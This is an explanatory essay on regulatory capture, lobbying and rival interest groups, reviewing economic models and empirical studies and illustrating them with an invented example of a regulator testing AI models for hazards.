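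Laffont and Tirole found this effect in the monopoly example, where better-organized neighbors raise the firm's profit. They call the firm and its neighbors "objective accomplices" because both benefit when Congress is uninformed. The neighbors may gain too, since Congress also has a reason to hold down output when it knows costs are high. In the testing case, the legislature could similarly keep some restrictions after a proven pass. Laffont and Tirole's remedies are thus weaker incentives for the firm and less discretion for the agency, and both have drawbacks.

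The alliance between the firm and its neighbors breaks down if Congress can do without the firm. Congress can then announce that it will close any firm with high costs. A low-cost firm gains nothing by posing as a high-cost one, so its profit disappears. Stronger neighbors make this policy more attractive to Congress, so their pressure may hurt the firm.

### When the legislature has interests of its own

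All of this assumes a legislature that wants to serve the public. *Communication Policy Reform, Interest Groups, and Legislative Capture* calls the agency model of capture naïve for this reason. Agencies are usually eager to please the congressional committees that oversee them and set their budgets, so capture may start with the committees. Laffont and Tirole concede that assuming a benevolent Congress oversimplifies. They suggest that the "agency" in their model could stand for a regulator and its friendly committee, and "Congress" for the rest of the legislature. This interpretation helps when a single committee favors the industry, but not when most legislators want what the industry wants.

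Spiller (1990), in *Politicians, Interest Groups, and Regulators*, treats the legislature and the industry as two principals competing for the same regulator. Each wants a different decision and can reward the regulator for it. The subtitle includes the phrase "Let Them Be Bribed" because legislators may benefit when an industry rewards regulators. If a regulator can expect an industry job worth 10 units more than the alternatives, candidates for the post should accept up to 10 units less in pay, or do favors worth that much for the politicians who appoint them. Legislators can therefore collect part of the industry's payment, which gives them less reason to stop it.

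Even Laffont and Tirole's benevolent Congress may similarly find it cheaper to let an outside group reward the agency than to pay the agency from public funds, if taxes waste more than the group's side payments do. Laffont and Tirole thought this unlikely in developed economies, where taxes waste relatively little.

### Later models with several groups

Martimort and Semenov (2008), in *The Informational Effects of Competition and Collusion in Legislative Politics*, study groups that know things the decision-maker does not. Two groups cannot pay the legislature and can influence it only by telling it which policy they would like best. The legislature wants the average of their two favorite policies, plus a fixed adjustment for the rest of society. On a scale from 0 to 1, with an adjustment of 0.2, it would choose 0.7 if it learned nothing. Each group has a reason to distort its answer, so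 the legislature must decide in advance how far to let the answers move the policy.

They find that when the groups' wishes are far from the legislature's, competition between the groups is better for both society and the groups. When the wishes are closer, a coalition whose members share information honestly does better, because the legislature can safely give its joint request more weight. A coalition whose members cannot trust one another is never the best arrangement. Competition is therefore not always an improvement, even when neither group can pay.

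In *Ideological Uncertainty and Lobbying Competition* (2008), also by Martimort and Semenov, two opposed groups offer payments to an official whose own views they don't know, so each risks paying for a decision the official would have made anyway. In Lefebvre and Martimort's model, where groups cannot see how hard an official works for them, groups on the same side free-ride on one another's payments. An advocacy group that gains allies may therefore gain less influence than the number of organizations suggests.

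The advocates in the testing case would join a cover-up if it paid, but some real campaigners might not bargain at all. In *Activists versus Captured Regulators*, Daubanes and Rochet (2013) study activists who do not respond to money and who confront a regulator captured by the industry. Neither a developer's bribes nor the legislature's rewards would sway these activists.

Martimort and Semenov acknowledge that agency models somewhat neglect competition among groups and may overstate decision-makers' ability to commit themselves. The testing case depends heavily on commitment. If the agency expects the legislature to break its promise of 15 units once the failure is public, the agency does better by taking even a small payment from the developer.

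### Forged evidence and unspoken favors

The rewards in the testing case also stop working if the agency can invent evidence, because an agency with proof of a pass would earn 2 units for reporting it and 15 for faking a failure. Some findings are hard to fake. If a model gives dangerous instructions during a test, others can check the saved record and may be able to repeat the test. A finding that a model is safe enough depends more on judgment, and an agency can make a pass more likely by choosing easy tests.

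An agency can also avoid unwelcome evidence by not looking for it. Laffont and Tirole assume that the agency's budget fixes its chance of finding proof, so their model leaves out developers that lobby to cut the testing budget. Such lobbying may be simpler than paying the agency to hide each failure it finds.

A separate example deals with claims that cannot be proved. A firm sells to two groups of customers, and the firm and the customers know which group costs less to serve, but Congress does not. Congress wants to charge that group less. The group that costs more to serve can pay the firm to lie about which group is which, and so get the lower price. If the difference in cost is small and only that group can pay the firm to lie, Congress does best to charge everyone the same price, which removes the reason to lie.

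If the cheaper group can pay as well, it can reward the firm for telling the truth. Laffont and Tirole find that Congress should allow such payments when they waste only slightly more than taxes do. One group's money then does offset the other's. A group that wants the truth has no reason to pay when evidence is impossible to forge, but it does once the firm can lie convincingly in either direction.

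The other doubtful assumption is that favors work like bribes under an enforceable contract. As in a menu auction, the parties may keep an illegal bargain only if they expect to deal with each other again. Estache and Wren-Lewis infer from a model by Martimort that shorter terms of office should make capture harder.

De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. But a regulator who has seen lenient colleagues move on to good industry jobs can tell, without any agreement, that leniency may be rewarded, so rules against bribery may have no effect.

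A future job may also be worth more to the official than it costs the developer, as in the menu auction. If it is worth twice as much, the legislature must offer a reward of 60 to prevent the developer's 30-unit deal, so the reward of 15 that would prevent a bribe is far too small.

Groups can also influence an official with threats instead of rewards, as in some of the models that Dal Bó (2006) surveys in *Regulatory Capture*. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, argues that even public-spirited officials may make bad decisions to keep interest groups quiet and their own mistakes hidden. If the advocacy group in the testing case can spend 1 unit on a campaign that does 10 units of damage to the official's career, the official may hide a pass despite the 2-unit reward. The small reward in the table may therefore greatly understate the group's power, which depends on the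 harm it can do as well as the money it can deliver.

### How much evidence supports the model

Direct evidence is scarce because people hide corruption. Estache and Wren-Lewis cite studies which found that electricity distributors in Latin America were less efficient in countries with more corruption. This is consistent with the weak incentives that Laffont and Tirole describe, but equally consistent with the simpler explanation that managers in corrupt countries spend their time seeking favors instead of running the firm.

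The evidence on future jobs is limited too. One study in the survey, by Cohen (1986), found that regulators became more favorable to a firm in the year before they went to work for it, but not earlier. The timing suggests that a job offer matters once it is close, although regulators who come to share a firm's views may also be more likely to join it. In Leaver's data on American electricity regulation, longer terms went with lower prices for consumers, which conflicts with the idea that long relationships lead to capture. She argues that regulators avoid challenging firms toward the end of a term, when their own reputations matter most for their next jobs.

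Weak incentives are poor evidence of capture. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress's lack of information weakens incentives even when nobody can influence the agency, and the risk of side deals weakens them further. A persuasive test would compare similar industries that differ in how easy side deals are to make. Counting bribes would not help, because the model predicts no bribes when the agency's rewards for reporting what it knows are high enough.

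The predictions about several groups have even less support. Theory generally suggests that adding supervisors or decision-makers reduces capture, partly because one official cannot safely hide what another may reveal. Estache and Wren-Lewis knew of no study that had tested this. Their survey also includes no test of whether a polluting firm earns more profit when environmentalists are better organized, or whether groups that want the truth reported have less power. To test the last claim, a researcher would have to know both what agencies found and what they reported, but an agency that suppresses a finding has little reason to keep a record of it.

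## When rival groups compete by supplying information

An agency's silence does less harm if an interest group can take the same evidence straight to the decision-maker. Groups often do this by commissioning studies, testifying at hearings and writing to agencies. A poor group may do better in a contest over facts than in a bidding war. In Tullock's lottery, whenever the developers spend more, the public must also spend more to keep the same chance of winning. But proof of a hazard is just as convincing however much the developers spend, so the public only has to pay to find and present it.

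In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when rival parties will reveal everything a decision-maker needs to know. In their model, as in Laffont and Tirole's, a party can withhold evidence but not forge it.

Suppose nobody has yet told the regulator in the invented testing example how hazardous AI models are. The best strictness is 2 if the hazard is low, 5 if it is medium and 8 if it is high, and the three hazard levels are equally likely. As before, the developers want a laxer rule than the regulator does, and the public wants a stricter one.

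A trusting regulator who hears nothing chooses 5. If both groups can prove how high the hazard is, even this regulator chooses the right strictness in every case. The developers will prove a low hazard to bring strictness down to 2, and the public's advocates will prove a high one to raise it to 8. If the hazard is medium, the regulator chooses 5 whether or not anyone speaks.

Now suppose only the developers can obtain the evidence, perhaps because they alone run the tests. They disclose evidence of a low hazard but withhold evidence of a high one. When the hazard is high, the trusting regulator therefore chooses 5 instead of the best rule, 8, which reduces total benefit by $360 million a year.

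A skeptical regulator can do better and learn the truth without hearing from an opponent. The developers would have proved a low hazard, so the regulator infers from their silence that the hazard is medium or high and responds with 6.5. Developers facing a medium hazard then prefer to prove it and get 5. Only a high hazard is now worth hiding, so the regulator responds to silence with 8, and the developers gain nothing by hiding it.

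This reasoning fails if the regulator doesn't know whether the developers have any evidence. Suppose their tests settle the question only half the time. Their silence may then mean they have no evidence, and the regulator's best response is 5.75. Developers who know the hazard is high can stay silent and get 5.75 instead of 8, which costs society about $203 million a year. An opponent with its own proof of the high hazard would prevent this by disclosing it.

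Milgrom and Roberts reached broadly similar conclusions. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows which facts matter and what the parties want. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or remove the decision-maker's need for sophistication and prior knowledge.

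In the example, the interests are opposed enough because one side always prefers the right decision to a wrong one and can prove its case. Five developers who all want less testing are no more useful to the regulator than one. *Strategic Communication Games* finds that opposed biases are essential for full disclosure in a model with two dimensions, as when a regulator must decide both how strict the tests are and who runs them. Both sides may also hide a fact that they dislike. For example, proof that the tests detect very little could embarrass both the developers who advertise their scores and the advocates who campaigned for testing.

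*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that when it costs money to present evidence, adding informed parties can leave a decision-maker worse off, because each party has less reason to pay for disclosure when another may disclose.

### Two advocates or one investigator

Someone also has to find the evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explained why two partisans may do this better than one neutral investigator. They assumed that nobody can observe how hard an investigator works and that pay can depend only on the final decision.

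Suppose a regulator can loosen a rule, tighten it or leave it alone. One search is for evidence that supports loosening, and another is for evidence that supports tightening. Each costs 1 unit and succeeds 40 percent of the time. If both succeed, or neither does, the regulator leaves the rule alone.

The regulator must pay a neutral investigator only when the rule changes, because an investigator who did nothing would collect any reward for an unchanged rule. One search produces a change 40 percent of the time, and two searches produce one 48 percent of the time, because the second discovery sometimes cancels the first. The second search costs 1 unit but raises the chance of a change by only 8 percentage points, so the investigator will do it only if the reward is at least 12.5 units. At that reward, the regulator pays an average of 6 units for two searches that cost 2 units in total.

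With two advocates, the regulator pays one only if the rule is looser and the other only if it is stricter. Each wins 24 percent of the time, so a reward of about 4.2 units covers the cost of a search. The regulator pays 2 units on average, which equals the total cost of the two searches. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no reward of this kind would persuade the neutral investigator to do both.

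The neutral investigator also has a reason to conceal evidence, because reporting two opposite discoveries earns nothing and hiding one of them earns 12.5 units. A fixed salary would remove that incentive, but also the incentive to search. Advocates conceal evidence that hurts their side, so an advocate for loosening will not report a hazard. This is harmless if the opposing advocate finds the same hazard, but harmful if the proof is in files that only one side can open. In that case, a salaried investigator with access to the files may reveal more than two opposing advocates would.

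*Partisan Advocates* drops the assumption that pay depends only on the decision. Even when a contract can reward the information itself, partisans cost less to hire than impartial experts, especially when they argue opposing sides. A government can also make advocates of its own officials, for example by having one ministry represent industry and another the environment. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, had considered advocates of specific interests as a source of information for public decisions.

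Interest groups don't need such a contract, because a developer profits directly from a looser rule. But the argument for advocates assumes that both sides expect to gain enough to pay for a search. If free-riding leaves the public's side with too little money, only the developers search. The rule then becomes looser 40 percent of the time instead of 24 percent, and it never becomes stricter. The regulator makes the wrong decision whenever the public's search would have succeeded, which is 40 percent of the time.

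### Why groups lobby their friends

Lobbyists often approach legislators who already agree with them, which seems wasteful if the aim is to change minds. Austen-Smith and Wright (1994), in *Counteractive Lobbying*, theorized that groups do this to counter opponents who are lobbying the same legislators.

Suppose an advocacy group values a friendly senator's vote at 50 units, and lobbying the senator costs 5. If nobody else approaches the senator, the vote is safe and the group doesn't need to lobby. But if developers present a study that has a 30 percent chance of changing the senator's mind, and a rebuttal would reduce that chance to 10 percent, the rebuttal is worth 10 units. That is more than it costs, so the group lobbies. If the two sides' efforts cancel out and the senator votes as expected, an observer might conclude that lobbying had no effect, even though either side would have done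 worse by staying away.

Austen-Smith and Wright tested the theory on the fight over Robert Bork, the conservative judge whom President Reagan nominated to the Supreme Court in 1987 and the Senate rejected. They analyzed which senators the groups for and against Bork lobbied, and found that groups lobbied friendly senators to counteract their opponents' lobbying.

The groups supplied a lot of information in the fight over Bork's nomination. Lane and Schoenherr (2019) studied the briefing books that groups sent to Arlen Specter, a Republican senator who eventually voted against Bork. DeGregorio and Rossotti, in *Resources, Attitudes and Strategies*, studied 59 organizations that took part and distinguished direct appeals to officeholders from media campaigns aimed at the public. Data on which senators a group contacted cover only the direct appeals.

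In *The Multiple Ambiguities of "Counteractive Lobbying"* (1996), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Beth Leech doubted that the Bork data supported the theory and argued that groups have other reasons to lobby their allies. Austen-Smith and Wright defended their account in *Theory and evidence for counteractive lobbying* (1996).

Data from one vote cannot easily settle this dispute. Both sides may lobby the same senator because he is undecided or sits on an important committee, without either reacting to the other. Groups may also brief friendly legislators so that those legislators will pass the information on, as in a newer version of the informational theory that *Lobbying and Democracy* describes. A better test would compare how often a group contacts its allies before and after an opponent appears. The Bork fight was also unusually public, with many organizations on each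 side, so it is a poor guide to lobbying over an obscure rule that only one industry is watching.

Later researchers have used the idea more widely. *Counteractive Lobbying in the U.S. Supreme Court* applies it to groups that try to influence the justices.

### Who pays for the opposing voice

Competition of this kind helps only if the rival groups are independent of each other. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) examined whether American corporations fund the nonprofits that appear to give regulators an independent view. Before a federal agency issues a rule, it usually has to publish a draft and consider public comments. If a bank and a charity for poor families make the same complaint, the agency may take it more seriously than if it came from the bank alone.

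Bertrand and colleagues used tax records to trace grants from the foundations of large American corporations. They matched the grants to comments from 2003 to 2016 on regulations.gov, the government's website for proposed rules. Their software identified 981,232 comments that appeared to come from organizations. The study covered about 11,000 nonprofits that had received at least one of these grants and commented at least once.

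In a given year, a firm and a nonprofit commented on the same rule 0.175 percent of the time. A grant in that year or the year before was associated with an increase of 0.133 percentage points, or 76 percent. This estimate compares the same firm and nonprofit at different times, so a lasting similarity in their interests cannot explain it. The increase is 46 percent in a stricter version that also accounts for how active each firm and nonprofit was that year.

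These percentages are large partly because the base is tiny. But about 10 percent of the average firm's comments were on rules that also drew comments from a nonprofit the firm had recently funded. The link was stronger in industries dominated by a few firms, as Olson's theory suggests.

After a grant, the wording of the nonprofit's comment was also closer to the firm's, by roughly 3 to 6 percent of a standard deviation. That is a small change, and several of the estimates are only marginally significant. Bertrand and colleagues found no sign that the two were using the same words to argue opposite positions, but they also found no measurable increase in how closely the tone of the comments matched.

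Agencies seemed to pay more attention to firms whose grantees had also commented. When an agency publishes a final rule, it discusses the comments it received. That discussion was more similar to a firm's comment, by 16 percent of a standard deviation, when a recent grantee had also commented. Among agencies that regularly name commenters, the firm's name appeared 33 percent more often. Accounting for the firm's spending on lobbyists barely changed these results. But they measure attention, and a regulator can discuss a firm's argument at length and still reject it.

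The Volcker Rule, which limits banks' speculation on their own account, is an example. Wells Fargo objected that the draft seemed to require banks to justify every transaction. The Black Economic Council, which had recently received a Wells Fargo grant, complained that the rule was too complex. The regulators then changed the wording to address the bank's concern. But several other commenters had raised the same concern, so it is unclear whether the council made any difference.

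The two main explanations for the overall pattern are that nonprofits change what they tell regulators in return for money, or that firms fund nonprofits that already agree with them about a coming rule. In the strictest test, grants made the year after a comment did not predict that the firm and the nonprofit had commented on the same rule. This counts against firms usually paying afterward, and against the two simply having similar interests around that time. It doesn't rule out the possibility that a firm sees a rule coming and looks for sincere allies. Bertrand and colleagues accept this possibility but question whether firms could target grants so precisely.

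Some cases look much more like a company buying a group's support. In 2014 a Florida utility doubled its donations to the state branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, while pressing regulators to restrict rooftop solar power and weaken energy-efficiency goals. The branch filed comments copied word for word from the utility's lobbying material. The regulators cited the comments and cut the efficiency goals by 90 percent. In St. Louis, Peabody Coal stopped funding an NAACP branch that had criticized coal to the Environmental Protection Agency. The NAACP's national office published a warning about such tactics in 2019. These cases show that firms sometimes use donations this way, but not how often, because journalists and campaigners look for the most striking examples.

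Sincere comments can mislead a regulator too. Suppose ten nonprofits have studied a rule, three agree with the firm, and none can afford to comment. If the firm funds those three, the regulator receives three sincere comments on the firm's side and none from the other seven nonprofits. If commenters had to disclose their funding, the regulator could give the three comments less weight, but it would still not hear from the other seven.

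Bertrand and colleagues estimate that firms gave $251 million a year to nonprofits that commented on the same rules as they did, compared with $538 million spent on lobbying the agencies. Many of those grants may have had nothing to do with regulation, but the study also leaves out donations that firms and their executives made directly, which are harder to trace.

### When money buys a stronger case

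Money can also buy persuasion openly. *Investing in Influence*, by the economists Stergios Skaperdas and Samarth Vaidya, models a decision-maker who takes no bribes and judges the evidence at face value. Spending produces evidence and arguments by paying for studies, experts and lawyers. If groups A and B spend *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, A wins with probability

*λ*ₐ*R*ₐ/(*λ*ₐ*R*ₐ + *λ*ᵦ*R*ᵦ).

This is Tullock's lottery with a weight *λ* on each side's spending. The weight is smaller for a group whose position is further from what the majority wants, and larger for one that the decision-maker is inclined to believe.

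Skaperdas and Vaidya apply this to a rich minority that wants no income tax and a poor majority that wants a 100 percent tax, with the revenue shared equally among everyone. They assume taxes do not discourage work. If the decision-maker has no other bias, a dollar the poor spend counts twice as much as a dollar the rich spend, because the majority wants the tax. The two sides then agree on a compromise that reflects their chances of winning.

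| Rich share of population | Tax rate if lobbying costs are equal | Tax rate after both sides invest in lobbying organizations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 46% | 24% |
| 20% | 33% | 6% |
| 10% | 18% | 0.5% |

(Skaperdas and Vaidya print 45 percent where the table has 24, but their formula gives 24.) The investments, in things like think tanks, permanent staff and connections, make later campaigns cheaper. The rich invest more, so their advantage grows.

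A smaller rich minority wins by more because each rich person has more to lose and each poor person has less to gain. As in Hillman and Ursprung's version of the lottery, each group lobbies only as hard as one member's stake would justify. If both groups were fully organized, each would lobby according to its total stake, and the two totals are equal because every dollar the rich lose goes to the poor. With equal lobbying costs, the poor's double weight would then give them a tax rate of 67 percent, however small the minority was. The extreme results therefore depend on weak organization as well as on money's power to persuade.

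They also depend on a decision-maker who, unlike Milgrom and Roberts's skeptic, doesn't ask what each side has left out. Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that judges and officials often have to decide on the public record. They point to the Volcker Rule, on which regulators heard overwhelmingly from financial institutions, and which ran to 430 pages by 2020. Paul Volcker, the former Federal Reserve chair it is named after, had said he wanted a four-page bill. Lobbying may explain much of that length, though speculation is also hard to separate from trading on behalf of customers. Their newer paper, *Political Capitalism vs the Public Interest*, models a similar contest between a group that represents the public interest and one that seeks private advantage.

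A poor group's chances therefore depend partly on what is in dispute. One saved record of an AI model giving dangerous instructions can outweigh many reassuring reports. But no single document can settle how much a testing rule will slow innovation over the next ten years, so the side that can pay for more forecasts has an advantage.

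## What evidence shows about money, opposition and alliances

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), the broadest study of American lobbying, followed 98 issues in Washington for about four years each, starting between 1999 and 2002. The richer side won only about half the time, less often than we would expect if money buys favors, studies and allies.

To avoid studying only famous disputes, the researchers drew organizations at random from lobbying reports, with more active ones more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the federal issue he or she had dealt with most recently. The answers ranged from trade with China to what Medicaid pays social workers in nursing facilities. The researchers then sorted everyone involved into 214 "sides", each made up of people who wanted the same outcome. About 40 percent of these advocates were government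 officials.

| Resource | Issues compared | How often the side with more of it won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recent former officials lobbying for it | 40 | 55% |
| Members | 64 | 53% |
| Lobbying spending | 64 | 52% |
| Business wealth | 37 | 48% |
| Campaign contributions | 64 | 47% |
| High-level government allies | 31 | 45% |

None of these figures differs from a coin toss by more than chance could explain. It mattered more whether a side was defending existing policy. After four years, policy had not changed at all on 58 of the 98 issues. A new law has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, and opponents can block it at any of these stages. When policy did change, the change was more often large (27 issues) than modest (13).

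The president mattered too. The researchers estimated that defenders of existing policy had an 88 percent chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29 percent chance if it was.

Money did help when one side had far more of it, but only 19 issues had such a gap. Much richer defenders of existing policy kept it in six cases out of seven, while much richer challengers changed it in five out of twelve, about the same rate as for all issues. A statistical model that accounts for other influences shows a moderate effect. Having far more resources than the opposition, rather than far fewer, raised defenders' chance of success over two years from 76 to 94 percent and challengers' from 17 to 32 percent. After four years, the effect was weaker for defenders and disappeared for challengers.

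The study probably understates the influence of money. It measured each organization's total resources, so a trade association that did little on an issue counted as if it had spent its whole budget on it. The sample also leaned toward Congress. Many of the lawyers and engineers who deal with agencies do not register as lobbyists, so the study undercounts small regulatory matters, where an industry would probably do best.

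### Why money can work without showing it

Opposing campaigns can hide each other's effect, as in counteractive lobbying. If each side in Tullock's lottery spends $50 million, each has an even chance, but if one side halved its spending, its chance would fall to one in three. Real opponents tend to match each other in resources. In Baumgartner and colleagues' data, the resources for and against change had a correlation of about 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

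Groups also spend most where they might lose. Suppose AI developers have a 95 percent chance of defeating one proposal without lobbying, so they spend nothing on it. They have only a 20 percent chance of defeating another, so they spend $20 million to raise it to 50 percent. The spending increased their chance of winning by 30 percentage points, but a simple comparison shows developers winning 95 percent of the time when they spend nothing and 50 percent when they spend $20 million.

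Alliances make it hard to see how a group's wealth affects its success. Rich organizations often work with poor ones, and everyone on the same side gets the same result. When drug companies and AIDS activists allied to seek federal money for patients' medicines, each company paid $5,000 toward the campaign and each activist group paid $500. They won, so a study that looked at each organization separately would record equal success for both.

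Earlier lobbying may have settled the most valuable questions. At the time of the study, banks earned fees and interest at almost no risk by making student loans that the federal government guaranteed. Congress repeatedly left this arrangement in place before ending it in 2010, so a count of new victories would miss most of what the banks had gained.

Influence can also keep an issue from getting serious attention. One lobbyist told the researchers that a close ally in Congress had voted as the lobbyist wanted on a bill but had not pressed colleagues to do the same, because the ally wanted to raise money from high-tech companies. The ally's voting record would not show that he had held back.

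### What a lobbying dollar buys

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2015) deals with some of these problems by modeling how much each side chooses to spend. It covers 538 energy policies that appeared in bills before Congress in 2007 and 2008, 45 of which were enacted. Kang tracked policies instead of bills because Congress often moves a provision from one bill to another. For example, a tax credit for solar power was in an energy bill that failed, and then became law as part of the bank rescue.

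Kang found that lobbying by the coal, oil and gas, nuclear and renewable energy industries changed a policy's chance of enactment by an average of only 0.05 percentage points. Opposition explains little of why the effect was so small, because opposing lobbies canceled only about 20 percent of each other's effect when both took part. Like the high estimates of the welfare weight in tariff studies, this suggests that money has very little effect on policy. Even so, the industries earned a return of 137 to 152 percent on their lobbying. For example, if $300,000 of lobbying adds 0.09 percentage points to the chance of enacting a policy worth $800 million, the expected gain is $720,000, a profit of 140 percent.

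The return depends on Kang's assumption that groups lobby until the last dollar only just pays for itself. Kang used this assumption to infer how much groups spent on each policy, because lobbying reports give only a group's total spending. The study therefore can't test whether lobbying is a sensible investment. It also leaves out environmental groups and takes the list of policies as given, so it excludes any influence over what gets into a bill. In the main version of the model, a dollar spent against a policy has a much larger effect than a dollar spent for it, but this difference disappears in an alternative version.

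A study of the Waxman–Markey bill of 2009 produced a much larger estimate. The bill would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. Rode and the economist Kyle Meng compared changes in companies' share prices with changes in the odds on a market where people bet on the bill's passage. From this they estimated what each company stood to gain or lose, which they then matched to its lobbying spending. They concluded that lobbying had reduced the bill's chance of passing from 55 to 42 percent. Companies that expected to lose lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*.

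The two estimates don't necessarily conflict. Most of Kang's 538 policies were minor provisions that never reached a vote, whereas Waxman–Markey passed the House and had a real chance of becoming law. But both estimates rely on a model of how spending turns into votes that cannot be fully tested against the data.

Investors apparently think lobbying is worth something to the companies that do it. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby the Most?*, published by the Center for Growth and Opportunity, examines a 2007 law that restricted American lobbying. Shares of companies that lobbied fell by 0.7 percent over three days and 1.4 percent over 21 days, after adjusting for the market. The three-day figure is better evidence because other news has less time to affect share prices.

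### Whose opinions predict policy

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion than Baumgartner's team. They checked whether 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002 happened within four years. They then compared the outcomes with the views of people at the middle and the 90th percentile of income, and with the positions of 43 interest groups. Affluent people and business groups appeared to have substantial independent influence, and average citizens little or none.

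The difficulty is that affluent and middle-income people mostly want the same things, and their support across the policies has a correlation of 0.94. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, found that the two groups agreed more than 90 percent of the time, and that the rich won only slightly more often when they disagreed. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, used a simulation to argue that the original test is prone to greatly underestimating the influence of average citizens.

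Gilens also studied only those policies on which income groups' support differed by more than 10 points, to separate the groups' influence. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) shows why this can mislead. The invented figures below illustrate the problem.

| Who likes the policy more | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
| --- | --- | --- |
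| The affluent | 20% | 30% |
| The affluent | 40% | 40% |
| The poor | 60% | 30% |
| The poor | 80% | 40% |

Within each pair, the policy with 20 points more support among the poor has a 10-point higher chance of adoption. But a line fitted through all four policies rises by only 2 points, as if the views of the poor hardly mattered. Statisticians call such a reversal or weakening Simpson's paradox. It arises here because the policies that the affluent like more tend to have less support among the poor, but pass more often at any given level of that support.

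In further simulations, income groups' views were so similar that Enns could not tell which group's views policy followed. Enns therefore treated the public as a whole, without claiming that every income group has equal influence. Public support and business-group support both predicted policy change, with no statistically significant difference between the two. Support from mass-membership groups predicted it less strongly. These correlations do not prove that either the public or business caused the changes.

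The data also do not cover billionaires. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which two schoolteachers can earn together. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), who discussed the article with Enns on his blog, finds it hard to believe that influence does not rise steeply above that level, and Enns agrees. Pollsters also ask about issues that many people have heard of, so testing a theory of quiet influence over obscure rules requires other evidence.

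### Comments, meetings and agency rules

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied 40 American agency rules, mostly about workplaces and transport, that had drawn fairly few comments. They recorded whether each comment asked for more or less regulation and compared the draft rule with the final one. Business wrote more than half of the comments. Final rules tended to move in the direction business commenters wanted, and the effect grew as their share of the comments rose. Other commenters had no such effect.

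This is closer to what Stigler would expect than anything in the studies of Congress, but it doesn't show why the agencies changed their rules. A company that shows a regulator that a deadline is impossible to meet has improved the rule, yet this would count as business influence in the same data. A fair test would need an independent measure of whether the final rule was better than the draft.

Comments also come late, after an agency has written a draft. In *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec (2013) studied the period before regulators published a draft of the Volcker Rule. The public sent thousands of letters, but most were copies of a form letter and few of the rest discussed details. Banks, their trade associations and their law firms accounted for nearly four-fifths of the meetings federal agencies held about the rule, and public interest groups, unions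 and similar organizations for about an eighth.

Meetings are evidence of access, but not necessarily of success. Banks wanted wide freedom to hedge their overall risks through trading. Then in 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades that it had described as a hedge, and the final rule required banks to tie each hedge to specific risks. The scandal may have helped supporters of a stricter rule more than thousands of letters did.

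### Rivals with enough at stake to fight

Consumers may not need to organize if some other powerful group has reason to defend their interests. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *American Capitalism* (1952) that economic power tends to create an opposing power. Large manufacturers could overcharge small shops, which gave chain stores a reason to grow large and bargain for lower prices. Steelmakers' power over their workers encouraged unions to form. Galbraith called this countervailing power, and thought government should help weak groups acquire it, as American law had done for unions in 1935. Stigler objected in 1954 that two powerful parties might divide the gains between themselves, leaving nothing for anyone else.

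The same reasoning applies to lobbying, for instance when AI developers disagree about a rule. One of the 98 issues in the sample was American banks' long effort to stop credit unions, which are nonprofit lenders owned by their customers, from taking on more kinds of members. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) reports that the banks kept losing in Congress and before the regulator despite their wealth. Credit unions had a direct stake in the rule, a friendly small-town image, and a federal agency devoted to keeping them financially sound. Their customers got more choice without having to organize.

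Banks and merchants, two rich industries, fought over debit card fees. When an American paid with a debit card, the shop's side paid the customer's bank a fee, which averaged about 44 cents by 2009. Shoppers never saw the fee, but merchants did, and in 2010 they persuaded Congress to make the Federal Reserve limit it. Consumer groups helped, arguing that lower fees would mean lower prices. The Federal Reserve first proposed a cap of 12 cents.

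In June 2011, before the rule was final, the banks' allies in the Senate tried to delay it. They won a majority, 54 to 45, but needed 60 votes. The merchants now had the advantage of defending existing policy, because the limit on fees they had sought as challengers a year earlier had become law. Later that month, after fierce lobbying by banks, the Federal Reserve set a higher cap of 21 cents plus 0.05 percent of the purchase, with another cent for banks that took steps against fraud. Including that extra cent, the cap on a $40 purchase was 24 cents.

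The merchants gained 20 cents on that $40 purchase, but it is much less clear whether shoppers gained. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, very few merchants said they had cut prices. This is weak evidence that shoppers missed out, because a saving of 20 cents is half a percent of the price and could easily be hidden by other price changes. Banks recovered part of their loss by charging more for accounts. Shops that sold cheap items sometimes did worse, because the card networks raised their fees on small purchases from much less than 21 cents to the cap.

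The design also helped a third group, banks with less than $10 billion in assets, which were exempt and could keep collecting higher fees. Such an exemption can protect small banks from a cost they cannot bear, and it leaves fewer banks with a reason to oppose the rule. The case supports both Galbraith's claim that one powerful industry can check another and Stigler's objection to it.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

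An industry may also support stricter regulation out of self-interest. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), using the example of laws in parts of the American South that banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because it closed their lawful competitors for a day. The two groups didn't have to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason for the law, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping it.

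Moral campaigners care most about whether a rule exists and achieves its purpose, while an allied firm that profits from the rule cares about who bears the cost. The firm may therefore prefer a version that burdens its rivals over one that does more good.

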